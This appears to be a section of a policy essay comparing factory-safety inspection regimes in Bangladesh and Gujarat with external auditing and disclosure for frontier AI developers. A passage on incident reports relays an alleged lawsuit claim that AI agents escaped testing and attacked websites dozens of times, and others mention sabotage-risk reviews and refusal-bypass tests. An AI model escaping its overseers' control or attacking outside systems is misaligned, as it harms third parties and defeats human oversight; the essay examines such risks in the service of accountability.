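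Duflo and colleagues left about half of the plants under the old rules. For the others, they changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
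- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been closest to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new ones applied because their incentives were different there, not because their skills or character had changed.

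Average pollution from the plants also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. For instance, a plant could have bribed a well-paid auditor if nobody had repeated the measurements. Random assignment would also have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of the work.

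The Accord had most of these features. Factories could not choose their engineers, a common fund paid for the inspections, and a second team could catch mistakes on follow-up visits. The Alliance's centrally run inspections shared some of these features, but its members' own inspections lacked the most important ones. Both programmes also had an advantage over the old system in Gujarat because the brands were paying for inspections of factories they did not own.

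### Who tests AI models, and on whose terms

AI developers are closer to the polluting plants. The company under examination usually decides who examines it, and sometimes pays for the work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the state of outside testing at the end of 2025. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the conditions at first hand, but their employers would gain business if developers had to undergo more audits.

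Research found that most outside evaluators got the same access to a model as any member of the public. A few received a model before its release, but rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. Evaluators and developers signed confidential contracts that set the scope of the tests, the evaluators' access and their right to publish. These terms differed from case to case.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have had some of the deepest access, including to models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet released. Taxpayers fund them, so they do not need developers' money, but the testing is voluntary and requires the developer's consent. They also struggle to match the salaries developers offer the same experts.

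Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have had comparable access in a few trials. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers had provided at most some internal documents, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, versions of a model without its safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances about particular facts. Evaluators had rarely, if ever, seen the training data or the model's internal workings.

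METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer can still decide not to invite METR back. Publication can also require the developer's approval. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had received confidential information. The Accord's steering committee had no power to approve or reject its inspector's reports.

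| | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Access and time | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord inspector | Brands, through a common fund | The inspector | Suppliers' factories, every three or four months | The inspector |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, on terms the developer accepts | Some internal material, usually for a few weeks | Depends on the agreement |
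| Private evaluators | Donors, or sometimes the developer | The evaluator, within the contract | Often public access only; days or weeks if before release | Depends on the contract |

Outsiders often cannot find out which terms applied to a particular model. Developers usually describe outside testing in a system card, the report they publish alongside a new model. Some name the evaluators, but Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentioned outside assessments without identifying who had done them. Readers therefore could not ask those evaluators how long they had to test the model or whether they agreed with the summary.

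Models also change faster than buildings, and the changes are harder for an outsider to see than a new floor on a factory. Developers have updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, and have switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

### Proposals for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want audits that cover the whole company, including its security, its internal decisions and the models it uses only in-house. Otherwise, they argue, an auditor could correctly approve a company's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

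Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and mostly trusts what the company says. This costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and could reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. A level 2 audit takes several months, costs $1 million or more and relies mainly on evidence the auditor checked directly. It could catch sloppy practice or a company that published only its best results. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to expose deliberate deception, such as hiding a large training run. They think level 3 is at least very difficult today, and level 4 is infeasible.

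They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI now and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Cost should not be an obstacle, because a large brand could owe the Accord about as much each year as a level 1 audit costs, and a leading AI developer has far more to spend on safety than a clothing retailer.

The weak point of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the timing of its rules on independence. At level 2, auditors would have to disclose their terms, avoid depending on a single client and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Only level 3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay them. The proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but developers could pay into a common fund long before anyone knew how to detect a hidden training run. In Gujarat, rules on qualifications and rotation did little good while the plants still chose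 and paid their auditors.

Random assignment would be harder because there are only a few good evaluators, and many specialise in one subject, such as biology or hacking. A developer could also reasonably object to giving its most valuable secrets to a firm it had not vetted. Companies in other industries handle this by letting outsiders examine sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. An independent body could also assign evaluators from a list of those who had passed security checks.

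Accuracy bonuses for model evaluators would need even more care. Two competent teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings. But if one team gets a model to design a cyberattack and another does not, the first team may be more skilled, and a bonus for matching the second team's result would penalise the team that found the danger.

Article 10 may be easier to copy. Outside evaluators have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developers, so they cannot repeat every internal test. They could review the developer's methods, rerun a sample of the tests and decide which results to accept. METR did a version of this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. But neither METR nor Anthropic's trustees, who can request such reviews, can stop the company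 from relying on an internal test they consider poor.

### What an AI inspector would inspect against

Engineers in Bangladesh could check a column against a building code, but AI evaluators have no settled equivalent. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations differ on which abilities are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, and they often do not state what result would make a model fail.

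They suggest that auditors should judge a company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A company can weaken the standard when that standard is its own policy. But an auditor with access to internal records could settle some disputes, such as whether OpenAI had assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project accused it of not publishing.

An auditor could also check many facts without a theory of how dangerous AI is, such as whether the company ran the tests it described, whether it released the same model it tested, and whether anyone overrode a decision to delay.

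The Accord's signatories agreed to inspections in May 2013 without waiting for a complete standard. The government was still reviewing its own rules, and article 9 let the inspector use international standards in the meantime. AI developers could also appoint an inspector first and agree on more detailed standards later. But the Bangladeshi engineers had a national code to start from and decades of experience with concrete. An AI inspector would have to rely much more on personal judgement. Developers would then have more grounds to dispute the findings and more reason to want an inspector who defers to them, so the protections in article 8 would matter even more.

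The rule about concrete strength may be the most useful part of the engineering standard for AI. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use it, but a failed attempt does not show that the ability is absent. Brundage and colleagues write that a level 1 auditor might, for example, find "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A developer could easily present this as good news, even if the auditor had only three weeks and limited access.

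The engineers in Bangladesh assumed that the concrete was weak until the owner proved otherwise. Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. But Anthropic itself chose to be cautious, whereas the owner of Sinha Knitting had to satisfy engineers who did not work for the factory.

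## What is published and who can check it

Unlike social auditors, the Accord's inspectors had to show their reports to workers' representatives and then to everyone else.

### The Accord's deadlines

Under article 11 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, the chief inspector had two weeks after an inspection to write a report. It went to the factory's managers, its health and safety committee, any union representatives there, the brands and the steering committee. If the factory had no working safety committee, the unions that had signed the Accord received the report in its place. The inspector then had to publish the report, along with any repair plan, within a period set by the steering committee of no more than six weeks. If the inspector found a severe and imminent danger, he or she had to tell managers, workers' representatives, the steering committee and the unions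 immediately.

Article 19 required the steering committee to publish a quarterly progress report and a single list of all the factories, including subcontractors, that supplied the signatories. It also provided for public statements by the inspector naming factories that were slow to make repairs.

The Accord kept secret which brand bought from which factory, and how much. Its staff needed this information because a brand's duties depended on its volumes. For example, each brand had to require inspections, repairs and training at factories that together made at least about 30% of its Bangladeshi production. The public couldn't check whether a brand had met that minimum or was paying its fair share of the budget.

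The Accord was slow to publish at first. Its first reports, on ten factories inspected the previous December, came out in March 2014, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Bangladesh Accord Issues First 10 Factory Inspection Reports* (2014). By mid-July engineers had carried out more than 800 inspections, but the Accord had published reports and plans for only 50 factories, according to ISHN's *Progress report* (2014). Even if each factory had separate fire, electrical and structural inspections, 800 inspections would cover more than 260 factories, so the Accord had probably missed its own deadline for many of them. The Accord later caught up, and Maquila Solidarity Network reports that it published a report on every factory it inspected, in English and Bangla, with photographs of the hazards.

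### What a stranger could learn about one factory

In *Structural Inspection Report* (2014), O'Dwyer and Dulay of the engineering firm Arup describe their visit on 10 May 2014 to Cotton Dyeing & Finishing Mills, a complex north of Dhaka. The published report includes their names, the names of the managers they met, and the factory's address and coordinates.

The inspectors found eight problems in the two main buildings. None needed immediate action, and the inspectors saw no reason to stop work. Within six weeks the factory had to produce a plan showing how much weight each floor could bear, and an engineer had to check whether cracks in the floors went deeper than the surface. Within six months an engineer had to review the steel roof, which had incomplete bracing, and correct the drawings, which didn't match the buildings.

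The knitting and dyeing building had two storeys and a permit for six. O'Dwyer and Dulay wanted calculations and concrete tests before anyone built higher. Anyone passing on the road could check for new storeys like the illegal ones at Rana Plaza. Workers could check other items, such as whether managers stacked fabric where the loading plan prohibited it.

Nobody could confirm from the report that the columns were strong enough, because the engineers had made only a visual survey, had not tested the materials, and had assumed that the owner had not plastered over any cracks. Although the report is public, it includes a notice that it is for the Accord's "private and confidential use" and that third parties should not rely on it, probably to protect Arup from lawsuits. The version online is a second issue, dated November 2019, with no list of what changed.

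An inspection report describes a factory on one day, so a reader who wanted to know what happened next needed the corrective action plan, where the Accord updated the status of each repair. The plans could be embarrassing. Engineers inspected Armana Apparel, a Gap supplier, in April 2014. More than two years later, it still had no approved fire alarm and had a nursery on the second floor, in breach of safety rules. Its managers said they had no other suitable place for the children.

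These details come from *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety* (2016), by the International Labor Rights Forum, Worker Rights Consortium, Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network. All four groups had signed the Accord as witnesses and were hardly neutral, but anyone who doubted them could look up the plan.

Readers can still look up individual factories in the International Accord's searchable list for Bangladesh, which gives a progress rate and a downloadable plan for each. According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Key information to help you navigate the factories page*, the rate is the percentage of the original issues that are fixed, so a missing sign counts as much as an overstressed column. One factory with 2,500 workers had a rate of 0% in the autumn of 2026. The International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* explains that since January 2026 the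 quarterly reports have used a revised method and shown progress on the most dangerous hazards separately.

### How the Alliance labelled its factories

The Alliance published a corrective action plan for each of 674 factories after their first inspections, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety overstates progress*. After that it published only a general label for each factory, such as "On Track" or "Needs Intervention", so a reader could not find out whether a particular factory had installed its fire doors.

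The four labour-rights groups tested these labels on 175 factories that supplied five Alliance members and also appeared in the Accord's records. The Alliance described 118 of them as on track or finished. According to the Accord's data, 99 of those 118 still had a serious problem with their structure, fire exits or alarms. The Accord labelled 89% of the 175 factories "Behind Schedule".

James Moriarty, the Alliance's country director, told the groups that "On Track" meant the Alliance was confident a factory would be substantially safe when the programme ended in 2018. This is a reasonable thing to forecast, but most readers would take "On Track" to mean that the factory was meeting its deadlines.

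Moriarty also argued that the Accord's information was out of date because the Alliance was making follow-up visits at many of these factories. The groups answered that the Accord asked every factory for an updated plan each month, and that managers would not lie to make their own factories look worse. Their answer is mostly persuasive, though a busy manager could send in last month's plan without lying. Outdated plans might explain some of the 99 cases, but probably not most.

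The labels also made the two programmes look very different to outsiders. In early 2017 the Accord listed 94% of its factories as behind schedule and the Alliance listed 35%, according to *Bangladesh Factory Safety*, although each programme put the share of problems fixed at about 75%. The Accord also published inconsistent counts, with one web page showing 58 factories that had completed their initial repairs and another listing only seven as "completed". It did not publish how many complaints it had received, whereas the Alliance published monthly figures on calls to its helpline.

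The Bangladeshi government's programme published less than either. It had inspected 1,549 factories by March 2016. It released some totals, but outside researchers could not get its inspection and repair reports. In 2018 an official at the labour inspectorate complained that its progress went unnoticed, which was predictable given how little the programme published.

Publication exposed the Accord's brands to criticism. Before the labour-rights groups turned to the Alliance, they used the Accord's data to publish a report and two updates on H&M's suppliers. H&M was soon answering questions about missing fire exits. It said that repairs were almost 60% complete at the factories where it was the lead buyer, and blamed delays partly on technology that was not available in Bangladesh, according to Quartz's *Most of H&M’s “best” factories in Bangladesh*. A company that publishes voluntarily might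 respond to such criticism by publishing less, but H&M could not because publication was part of the contract.

### Scoring the White House commitments

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to publish about their safety promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from public documents whether the 16 companies that made the White House pledges had kept them.

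The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the pledges. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company scored a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

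Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreeing on 24% is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to vague commitments. It is hard to decide, for example, whether a company has kept a promise to work on "protecting children".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%.

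| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Attacking models to find dangers | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

The highest average is misleading because half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and most of these received full marks for a commitment that did not apply to them. Without this commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

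On securing model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 23%, which comes from a chart that awards Palantir full marks. Their text lists Palantir among the zeros, and 17% fits that list.)

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. A company may have excellent security that it prefers not to discuss, and some of the 16 hardly develop models of their own.

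The scores can also be too high. A company got its point for publishing a description of what it did, and nobody visited to check whether the description was true. A high score is therefore better evidence of openness than of safety. The equivalent in Bangladesh would be to grade factories on what their owners had posted on their websites.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that they fit each company's role in the industry. They also recommend that the public be able to verify commitments, for instance through a company report six months later on what it did about each promise. These proposals are sensible, and specifying goals and evidence would have prevented many arguments over scores. But someone else would still need to check what a company reports about itself.

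### The 2026 scorecards

Scorecards that cover more than one set of promises have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Seven experts, some of them also campaigners, read the evidence on each company and graded it in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

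| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

The top three companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which concerns the danger of losing control of very advanced AI. One reason may be that sharing information is easier, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a system much more capable than its makers.

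The grades depend on the judgement of seven experts, and the Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C came from broad agreement or from a mixture of Bs and Ds. The institute publishes the evidence the experts used, which ran up to 3 June 2026. It also surveys companies on matters they rarely publish, such as protection for whistleblowers. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Scorecards can therefore add to the public record, although companies can decline to answer.

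Another approach is to test the models directly. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which uses common tricks to get past a model's refusals. A day later, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, did worst.

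Such tests do not rely on a company's description of itself, and another team with access to the same model can repeat them. But they cover only models that outsiders can use, not experimental ones like those behind the Hugging Face attack.

### System cards and incident reports

A system card can describe a model's abilities, the dangers its developer tested for, the results and the safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of 2024 all 16 companies in their study reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. New laws require large developers to publish more about their risk assessments.

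The developer still writes the card, which makes it resemble an inspection report written by the factory owner, sometimes with a paragraph about an engineer's visit. Cards also come out with new models, so they are a poor way to learn about problems that appear six months later or in a model the company never releases.

Incident reports could fill that gap, but the public cannot request those that developers file under SB 53. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests what such reports might contain. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. If that is right, an official with legal powers learned something that no one could have learned by scoring OpenAI's publications.

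The number is hard to interpret without more detail. Eighty lapses that staff caught within seconds would be much less worrying than eighty escapes onto the internet. A public record of each incident's date, severity and outcome would let readers tell the difference, and it would not need to describe how the agents got out.

### The case for secrecy

Garment brands had a commercial reason to hide their suppliers and order volumes, since a rival could approach a good factory or guess from a fall in orders that a product was selling badly. This argument is stronger for volumes than for names, because Gap, Target, VF and Hudson's Bay already published lists of their suppliers. Walmart did not, but the labour-rights groups identified 102 of its factories from US import records and inspection reports that turned up in a web search.

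Factory owners complained, with better reason, that an owner who let inspectors in and started repairs might lose orders to a rival whose faults nobody had published. Article 20 had already called for a protocol to protect suppliers that cooperated fully.

AI developers have commercial secrets too, and theirs are probably worth more because training methods cost a great deal to develop and are easy to copy once known. Developers also have a reason for secrecy that the garment industry lacked. A published list of missing fire doors helps workers and is of little use to anyone else, but publishing a way past a model's safeguards could help someone build a weapon, and publishing details of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them.

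This justifies withholding methods, but not everything connected with them. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, which probably gave thieves little help. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

The Accord dealt with the same problem by giving its staff information that it withheld from the public. AI developers could divide their information in a similar way:

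| Subject | What everyone could see | What only an inspector should see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Which tests the developer ran, on which model, who ran them and for how long | The prompts and techniques that produced dangerous results |
| Results | Whether the model crossed a threshold | Detailed findings on weapons and hacking |
| Weight security | Which protections exist and whether an outsider has checked them | How they work and where they are weak |
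| Incidents | Date, severity and whether the developer has fixed the cause | Details an attacker could still use |
| Unreleased models | Whether any is more dangerous than the public ones | How the developer trained it and exactly what it can do |
| Overdue safety work | What is late and by how long | Reasons that involve trade secrets |

Some information could move from the right-hand column to the middle one over time. Software companies often fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and AI developers could do the same with many weaknesses. This would not work for a model with open weights, because the developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

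Developers may object most to revealing anything about unreleased models, since even a hint of what these models can do could help competitors. But the public has a strong interest in knowing whether a company is internally using a model it considers too dangerous to sell. A short statement from an inspector could tell the public this while revealing much less than a system card would.

Inspectors may soon have more access to frontier AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given these developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. One draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Two other draft bills would rely on independent verification organisations.

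Outsiders would still have to trust conclusions that these auditors and evaluators drew from evidence nobody else could see. Trusting them would be easier if an auditor could publish an unfavourable conclusion without the developer's approval and name a developer that was late with its safety work, as the Accord's inspector could name a factory.

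## How hazards get fixed, who pays and who loses business

A factory owner could tolerate a bad report on a website as long as orders kept coming, but the Accord's brands had promised to stop ordering if the owner did not make the repairs.

### From a missing alarm to lost orders

If an engineer found that a factory had no proper fire alarm, the factory's corrective action plan listed the alarm with a deadline. Article 12 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* required every brand that used the factory to make the owner meet the deadline, though the schedule had to leave enough time for major renovations. The owner had to import the system, since nobody made one in Bangladesh, and install it.

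Even then, the alarm did not count as fixed. In the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report October 2025* (2025), a hazard is "in progress" until the factory reports the repair, "pending verification" until an engineer returns, and "corrected" once the engineer has confirmed the work.

If the owner missed the deadline, the brands had to start the warning process in article 21. RMG Sustainability Council (2022) sets out the current procedure in three stages:

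1. The factory receives a letter with new deadlines and must report back within five days.
2. If it misses those deadlines too, its managers must meet the brands and any union at the factory, and agree to a dated plan.
3. If the plan fails, all the signatory brands stop buying from the factory. The RSC publishes the decision and passes the case to government inspectors.

An owner could try to replace one lost customer, but the third stage cut off about 200 at once. Until May 2019, that stage also applied automatically to every other factory in the same company group.

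Losing these customers did not necessarily close a factory. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) points out that the owner could still sell to Russia, to other Asian countries or within Bangladesh, under the government's weaker supervision. Some owners started again. In February 2016 the Accord cut off Sidko, a factory in a rented six-storey building in Dhaka. One of its owners, Sadaf Saaz Siddiqi, said that the family had spent more than $100,000 on improvements and that the Accord kept changing its demands. Two years later, Siddiqi was building a new three-storey factory with modern safety equipment.

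### Who paid for the repairs

The brands' fees paid for inspectors and trainers, not for repairs such as fire doors. Article 24 of the Accord capped each brand's fee at $500,000 a year, but most paid far less. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) puts the Accord's budget at about $11 million a year, an average of roughly $50,000 for each of its 220 brands.

The Accord estimated that repairs cost an average of $250,000 per factory, which comes to about $408 million for the 1,631 factories it was supervising in early 2018. That is more than seven times the programme's five-year budget.

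Factory owners had to find most of this money, though the Accord gave them two kinds of help. Article 22 required brands to agree terms that made repairs affordable, whether through prices, loans, joint investment or direct payment. The two arbitration cases ended without a decision on how much a brand had to do to comply. Under Article 23, brands promised steady orders for two years, but only to their larger and longer-term suppliers, which made at least about 65% of each brand's Bangladeshi goods. The promise expired in 2015. According to Anner, 823 factories still lacked alarm systems that met the code in March 2018. Many owners therefore lost the promise of steady orders long before they finished the expensive work.

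The Alliance made no promise about orders. Its members offered up to $100 million in loans, loan guarantees and other help, half of it in guarantees from Walmart. Few suppliers took up either programme's offers. The Accord had arranged help from buyers at only about 100 factories by early 2018. Walmart and the Accord both told Barrett and colleagues that owners preferred to borrow locally or use their own cash. Owners may also have been reluctant to show their accounts to customers who would soon be negotiating prices with them.

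Some suppliers received substantial financial help. One reports, in a testimonial published by the International Accord, that the programme paid 75% of the cost of a fire system and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. The retailer C&A paid for repairs at two of its suppliers.

The owners complained mainly about prices. Anner surveyed 223 Bangladeshi suppliers in 2016 and early 2017. They reported that the average price of a garment had fallen from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016, and that European buyers were paying 9% less. The survey has weaknesses, because its price comparison starts two years before the Accord and the owners' association helped arrange the visits. But trade data also show that the price of cotton trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% after Rana Plaza, and kept falling between 2015 and 2017 while cotton became more expensive.

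Rubana Huq, who ran one of the largest garment manufacturers, asked buyers in 2016 for another 15 to 20 cents per garment, about 3 to 4% of the average price in the survey. Walmart held that suppliers should include the cost of safety in their quotes. That is reasonable if buyers accept the higher quotes, but a supplier that added the cost of a sprinkler system could lose the order to one that did not. Buyers as a group do not seem to have raised prices to pay for the repairs.

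### Why the Alliance's repair rates looked better

The Alliance reported more factories with finished repairs than the Accord did in both late 2017 (FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*; Ecotextile News' *Lucky 13 for Bangladesh Alliance*) and April 2018 (Barrett and colleagues).

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories complete, late 2017 | 120 | 247 |
| Factories complete, April 2018 | 127 of 1,631 | 330 of 666 |
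| Hazards fixed, April 2018 | 85% | 88% |
| Factories cut off by April 2018 | 96 | 168 |

In April 2018, half of the Alliance's factories counted as complete, compared with 8% of the Accord's, but the programmes defined "complete" differently. An Accord factory had to fix every hazard from its initial inspection, including minor ones, and engineers had to verify each repair. An Alliance factory had to finish only the "material" items in its initial plan, so it could qualify with smaller repairs outstanding. Neither definition included hazards that engineers found on later visits. At one point, 107 Accord factories had completed their initial repairs, but only 25 of them had also fixed everything found since, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*.

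The Accord's overall repair rate also included repairs that factories had reported but engineers had not yet checked, which was a looser standard than the one it used to define a finished factory. According to Anner's figures, engineers had verified repairs to 97,235 of 131,953 hazards by March 2018, or 74%. Including unverified repairs, the total was 83%.

The Alliance's rate benefited from leaving out the factories it had dropped. The Alliance had suspended about a fifth of the factories it inspected, while the Accord had cut off about a twentieth, and the table's rates exclude both groups. If the excluded factories had about as many hazards each as the others, and had fixed less than about two-thirds of them by the time they were dropped, including them would put the Accord ahead. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, but a factory that loses its customers for failing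 to make repairs has probably not made most of them.

The Alliance improved further before it closed in December 2018, reporting that its factories had completed 93% of repairs but only 90% of the repairs most critical to life, according to The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018). By then 428 factories had finished their material repairs. The programme had cut off 178, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018).

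Cheap repairs were the easiest in both programmes. By early 2018, 96% of the Accord factories with lockable gates across their exits had removed them, which takes little time or money. Only 41% of the Accord factories with inadequate fire alarms had installed a system that engineers had verified. Some factory owners rented their buildings and could not get the landlord to pay for repairs, or shared them with businesses that had no interest in the work.

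In March 2018, the Accord listed 1,247 factories as behind schedule, more than three-quarters of the total. According to Just Style, a single overdue item put a factory in this group, so the label covers both factories waiting for one imported part and those that had barely started.

### Whether losing orders worked

By September 2016 the Accord had cut off 41 factories and the Alliance had suspended 97, Donaghey and Reinecke report. The Alliance had begun to take action against another 138. Since the Alliance covered about half as many factories as the Accord, it had dropped roughly five times as large a share. This suggests that brands will sometimes punish suppliers even when no contract obliges them to. The Alliance's contract left each member to judge whether a factory was unsafe, but in practice members agreed to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs.

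The Accord may have been more patient because its unions wanted to protect workers' jobs. Dropping a factory raises a programme's repair rate without making the workers there any safer, so the number of suspensions is a poor measure of success. A better measure is whether the threat of suspension leads other owners to make repairs.

Matthew Amengual and Greg Distelhorst tested a similar threat in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*. They compared factories supplying Gap that had narrowly failed its labour audits with those that had narrowly passed. The two groups should have been much alike apart from the grade, so later differences were probably due to it. A failing grade led to better conditions when Gap's buying decisions depended on it, but had no comparable effect when they did not.

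The study measured compliance with labour standards, not structural safety, and a factory can learn to pass an audit without improving much. But the study helps explain how the Alliance got repairs done without a binding contract between brands and unions. Brands could threaten to stop ordering from factories that didn't make repairs, and Gap, which had refused to sign the Accord, could make that threat on its own. The Accord's contract also required brands to carry out the threat, even when they would have preferred to keep a cheap supplier.

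The Bangladeshi government's own programme, which oversaw factories that supplied neither group of brands, shows how much harder it was to get repairs without this threat. By February 2018, only 21 of the 754 factories it was following up had finished their repairs, and only 109 had done more than half. The government threatened to cancel the export licences of factories that had not finished by April. Few people believed it would give up so much foreign income, and an Alliance official said he had more chance of "buying a house on the moon" than of seeing the repairs finished on time. These factories were probably also poorer, so their lack of orders from the two groups of brands does not explain the whole difference.

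### Repairs by June 2026

The share of factories that had finished all their initial repairs grew slowly after 2018, reaching 29% in March 2022 (International Accord, 2023) and 35% in October 2025. Brands kept adding new factories, which held the share down.

By 30 June 2026, engineers had recorded 156,325 fire, electrical and structural hazards at 1,773 factories and verified that 81% were fixed, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Factories had reported fixing another 7%, which engineers had not yet verified. The report labels the combined 88% "Pending Verification", although that figure includes the verified repairs.

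Much of the fall from the 92% rate that the International Accord reported in 2022 comes from a change of method. The old rate covered only hazards found in initial inspections and counted repairs that no engineer had checked. The new rate also covers hazards found on later visits, and verified repairs are shown separately.

Adding the later hazards made little difference, because factories had fixed 81% of both the initial and the later ones. Whether reported repairs count alongside verified ones matters more. The closest match to the old measure counts initial hazards verified or reported as fixed, which gives a June rate of 87%. The remaining five-point gap probably reflects the new factories, whose owners had only just begun their repairs.

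| Hazard, 30 June 2026 | Number found | Verified as fixed | Verified or reported as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fire safety | | 69% | 83% |
| Escape routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
| Fire alarms | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| All electrical safety | | 92% | 95% |
| Wiring diagrams | 2,799 | 73% | 81% |
| All structural safety | | 74% | 78% |
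| Engineering assessments | 15,998 | 73% | 77% |
| Strengthening of buildings | 12,428 | 74% | 79% |
| Boilers (not in the overall rate) | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

The overall repair rate makes progress look better than it is, because electrical hazards are often cheap to fix and in 2018 made up half of all the hazards found. Thirteen years after Rana Plaza, engineers had not verified repairs to about 6,400 problems with escape routes, and factories had not even reported fixing about 2,800 of these.

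The boiler figures are low partly because the checks began late. The 2013 Accord did not cover boilers, and in 2017 one exploded at Multifabs, an Accord factory, killing 13 people. Brands and unions agreed to add boilers in 2019, but factory owners resisted. *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by Clean Clothes Campaign and two other labour-rights groups, reports that in December 2024 the RSC had still not completed the required inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. A month later, a boiler that the RSC had not reported inspecting exploded at HDF Apparels and injured at least 30 people.

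Regular follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025, so the gap between 13% and 73% mostly reflects reported repairs that engineers had yet to check. Nobody knows how many of those reports are true. Results were better for the most dangerous boilers. Of 641 with critical faults, engineers had confirmed repairs to 51%, while 36% were out of use until their owners fixed them and 13% had shut down permanently.

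### A weaker threat

Factories have become much less likely to lose their orders. The RSC moved 24 factories to the third stage in 2021 but only five in the first ten months of 2024, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. In October 2025, 331 factories were in the first two stages, and none reached the third.

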